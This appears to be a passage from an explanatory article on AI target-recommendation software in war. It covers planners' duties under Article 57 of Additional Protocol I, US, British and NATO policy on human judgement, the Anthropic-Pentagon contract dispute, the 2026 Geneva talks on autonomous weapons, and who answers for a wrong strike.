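The calculation counts soldiers and civilians alike, but the law of war does not weigh their lives so simply. The calculation also depends on the unpublished error rate. A commander who says that delay causes more deaths than it prevents may be right, but needs to know roughly how often the proposals are wrong.

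Delay usually matters much less when the target is a building. Staff can compare most buildings with a recent picture before the aircraft take off, so this check need not delay the strike.

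## Law, military policy and responsibility

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the people who plan an attack to find out what they are attacking. Their main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A commander who could check a building against a recent picture before take-off but doesn't may therefore be breaking the law.

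More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, so the treaty did not bind American, Israeli or Iranian forces in the 2026 war. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, regards the core of Article 57 as customary law that binds every state. The United States accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions, although it disputes other parts of the Protocol.

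### What planners have to do

Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

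Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. They must give civilians advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Under other articles, planners must treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of that person's status, and if they are unsure whether a school or a house is in military use, they must presume that it is not.

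When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Many other states read the word much the same way. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide therefore has to check less than a planner with a week.

Planners meet the duty to verify by making every feasible check, whatever the strike turns out to hit. An officer who does this and still hits a farmer has not broken this rule, but one who skips an easy check has, even if the truck turns out to be full of rockets. Major Pratt and Major Holm destroyed identical trucks, but probably only Holm did what Article 57 requires.

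### Can approving a proposal be enough?

The article does not require a person to verify a target by eye. Commanders have long relied on radar and on other people's analysis, and they can rely on software too if they have good reason to think it works in the conditions at hand. Approving a machine's proposal can therefore be lawful, depending on which further checks were feasible. In Pratt's case, a drone was available to watch the barn and a linguist could have listened to the call.

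Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the better reading is that whoever set Pratt's pace shares his duty to verify. His headquarters might argue that nothing more was feasible in the forty seconds he had, but it chose that pace. If a force could excuse missing checks by sending an officer more proposals than he can read, the duty would mean very little.

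The law gives no percentage for how sure an officer must be. Suppose the software on Pratt's screen is the program from the earlier example, which developers could call 95% accurate although only 15% of the objects it flagged were military. An officer who knows the 15% figure can't reasonably treat a flag as verification, but one who has heard only the 95% figure might do so in good faith. Whether an approval is defensible can therefore depend on whether the officer received the test report.

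Better software can also increase what the law requires. Once a program can compare a target with public maps in a few seconds, the comparison is feasible, and a force that owns the program will struggle to explain not using it.

Software is less help in judging whether civilian harm would be excessive. It can estimate how many people are in a house, but planners have to compare that number with the military advantage of the specific attack. Israeli officers described a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A fixed limit can't replace the comparison, because killing one junior militant may bring far less military advantage than killing another.

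The duty to cancel an attack depends on somebody being able to see that something is wrong. The law does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, but the choice of weapon is one of the precautions it requires. A planner attacking a target beside a village may therefore struggle to justify using a drone that will lose its link a minute before impact when a weapon with a reliable link is available.

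### A rule about weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. The directive sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists three further requirements in its summary. A weapon must perform reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. If the weapon uses AI, its design and use must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.

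The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every case. This flexibility is sensible for a rule that has to cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town, but it also makes the rule very hard to break. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguity in the 2012 version and kept the same phrase.

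For AI that recommends targets, the bigger problem is the directive's scope. The Department of Defense excludes from it unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". In the truck example, the surveillance drone is unarmed, so the directive does not cover it. The software that labelled the truck and proposed the strike is arguably not a weapon system, so the directive may not cover it either. The directive does cover the armed drone, but as a semi-autonomous weapon, because an officer selected its target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they need not review semi-autonomous ones, so the whole chain could go into service without that review.

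A lawyer could argue that the targeting software is part of the weapon system, because American military usage defines a weapon system as a weapon plus the related equipment it needs. The directive would then cover a great deal of software, including some that is not usually thought of as a weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties to check that any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" is lawful, but states have not agreed on whether this includes targeting software.

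The revision that President Trump ordered in June could have settled this, but the Pentagon had still not released it in late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post report. The White House order does not specify how the text should change. It requires the new version to follow a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also of using only AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to a usable test than "appropriate" is.

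Congress may write the older phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to have systems that let commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But the committee kept the flexible wording, and a commander can have ultimate responsibility for a strike without knowing what the target was.

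### Guidance and the people to apply it

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. The Pentagon already had six principles for responsible AI, dating from 2021, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into whether developers follow these principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

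The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically or support tactical decisions. Most of the officials said they had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.

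Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Identifying a risk can also be a sign of good work. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because without monitoring, people may not notice when the software starts to fail in new conditions.

The principles are in a memo and are not binding. The office that helps to teach them was authorised in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendation to fix the staffing, but the auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

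### Britain and NATO

The Cove compares the American formula with similar ones in Europe. NATO's principles for AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover recommendation software as well as weapons. They also include explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a system proposed a target. Allies have promised to follow these principles, but NATO has no inspector to check that they do.

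British defence policy promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". What counts as meaningful control therefore depends largely on the context. If a salvo of missiles is approaching a ship, appropriate involvement may consist of switching on the defences. The policy does not guarantee that a person will choose each target.

Critics in Britain have sought a firmer commitment. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of the weapons' life. The government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but declined to adopt a definition. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new system breaks the promise. A force under attack by hundreds of cheap drones has a reasonable case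 for letting machines choose which drone to shoot down first, but that case does not extend to choosing targets among people in a village. Britain's wording is too broad to separate the two situations clearly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The firms that supply AI can also set limits on its use. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for Pentagon AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven, wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

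Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He did not object to using them for intelligence analysis or operational planning. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic excluded, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may conduct. After the talks failed, it designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. By October it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

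The Pentagon's argument is strongest on reliability of supply. Officers who have cut their staff because they have Maven can't easily go back to spreadsheets if a company switches off a model during a war. Voters also didn't choose the company. The White House sided with the Pentagon in June, in a memorandum that requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations describes this rule as largely a response to the Anthropic case.

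Anthropic's strongest argument is that "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A developer may also know better than its customer how a model fails. But a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for a law, since the company can change them and a competitor may offer fewer restrictions. The two sides' main concerns are partly compatible. A firm could promise never to cut off a system during a war and still refuse, before signing a contract, to supply it for a particular weapon.

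The dispute had little to do with what Claude was reportedly doing at the time. IANS cites a Washington Post report that one of the company's chatbots helped American forces find almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If people approved those targets, as American officials maintain, the exception for fully autonomous weapons did not cover that use. Either side's terms would have allowed Pratt's forty seconds.

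### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Their review conference, held every five years, ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026.

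A group of government experts has a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and then recommend what legal force it should have, which could include a binding protocol, according to Anews. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president told reporters that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

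Many states wanted more, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported having such rules fairly soon. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. France sought a compromise that mixed binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

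The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to write them. American diplomats have argued for years that existing law already covers these weapons and that autonomy could make some attacks more precise. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing law does apply, but as the directive shows, a general duty leaves a lot of room for argument about a particular machine. Campaigners say the countries leading in this technology oppose binding rules because they want to develop it without restrictions.

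Russia also held up the conference by blocking its agenda on the first day. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* contrasts this with an October vote at the United Nations in which 163 states backed a call for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China and Iran. The supporters would have won easily if the conference decided by majority vote.

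AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risks, complaining that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". States could still negotiate a treaty outside these talks, which require consensus. Those that were tired of waiting did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty could be much stricter than a consensus text, but it wouldn't bind the armies that use the most AI. A consensus text might bind those armies, but it would probably require very little of them.

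For software that only recommends targets, the more important decision may have come in September, when the experts were finishing the text for the conference to consider. One draft provision would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. American and Russian diplomats had it removed, The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the closed talks. The diplomats also removed requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and the final text does not mention explainability or traceability. It still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

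The deleted provision would have had limits, since Pratt did, in a sense, review the truck. But it addressed AI target identification more directly than any other part of the text, and the new mandate allows states to restore it. To improve on current practice, states would have to specify what a reviewer must receive, such as evidence that did not come from the system.

### Who answers for a wrong proposal?

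Suppose Pratt approves a strike on a truck full of onions and the driver dies. His state bears the clearest responsibility, because a state answers for violations by its armed forces. The driver's family would not need to prove which officer or program made the mistake, but they would need a court that could hear the claim or a government willing to admit the error. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility even for Minab.

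Pratt would be hard to convict of a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and he believed the label. Some tribunals have also convicted people for reckless attacks. That might cover an officer who knew that the software failed at dusk and approved a strike anyway, but Pratt didn't know. A military court could still punish him for neglecting his duty, a lesser offence that depends on what his orders told him to check.

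The next person who might be held responsible is Pratt's commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty if he knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits this case badly because software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, and Pratt didn't commit one either if he made an honest mistake. There may therefore have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Just Security describes a similar problem in the case of the scattered tanks, where it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for what a swarm did afterwards.

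A prosecutor could instead try to hold the commander directly responsible for setting up a reckless process, such as demanding a decision every forty seconds after reading that the software mislabels crates at dusk. That would put the blame closer to the cause, but the prosecutor would need evidence of what the commander knew, and the commander could argue that other headquarters worked the same way.

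Suppliers are even further removed from responsibility. Palantir said after Minab that it was not responsible for the underlying data. American courts shield military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. The last condition gives a company a reason to disclose its software's weaknesses, at least to its customer.

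In a passage on the civil liberties and privacy of Americans, the White House memorandum says that commanders remain responsible and accountable at every level. The passage does not cover foreign civilians abroad.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, people may blame whoever was operating the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and that this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

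One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

A later accident shows that the person in the crumple zone can be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had repeatedly misclassified her, Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely needs intervention, which people do badly.

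Pratt is in much the same position. He could have telephoned the colonel, so he isn't blameless. But other people chose the software, set the pace, decided what his screen would show and made rejection harder than approval. If the inquiry stops at his approval, those choices can remain in place for the next officer.

Military history only partly supports Elish's prediction. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Navy did not discipline the captain, and he later received a medal for his service in command. Nobody was punished for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Armed forces may be more likely to conclude that everyone followed the procedure and the result was a tragic mistake than to scapegoat a junior officer, but either response leaves the procedure unchanged.

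A force could reduce both risks by making people sign for the decisions they control. An official would certify the conditions in which the software works, a commander would set the pace and the minimum checks in writing, and someone would be responsible for keeping each target record up to date. Pratt would then be responsible for making the checks he had the time and means to make. After a wrong strike, investigators could examine each decision separately, and the colonel would have to explain why the pace was set at forty seconds.
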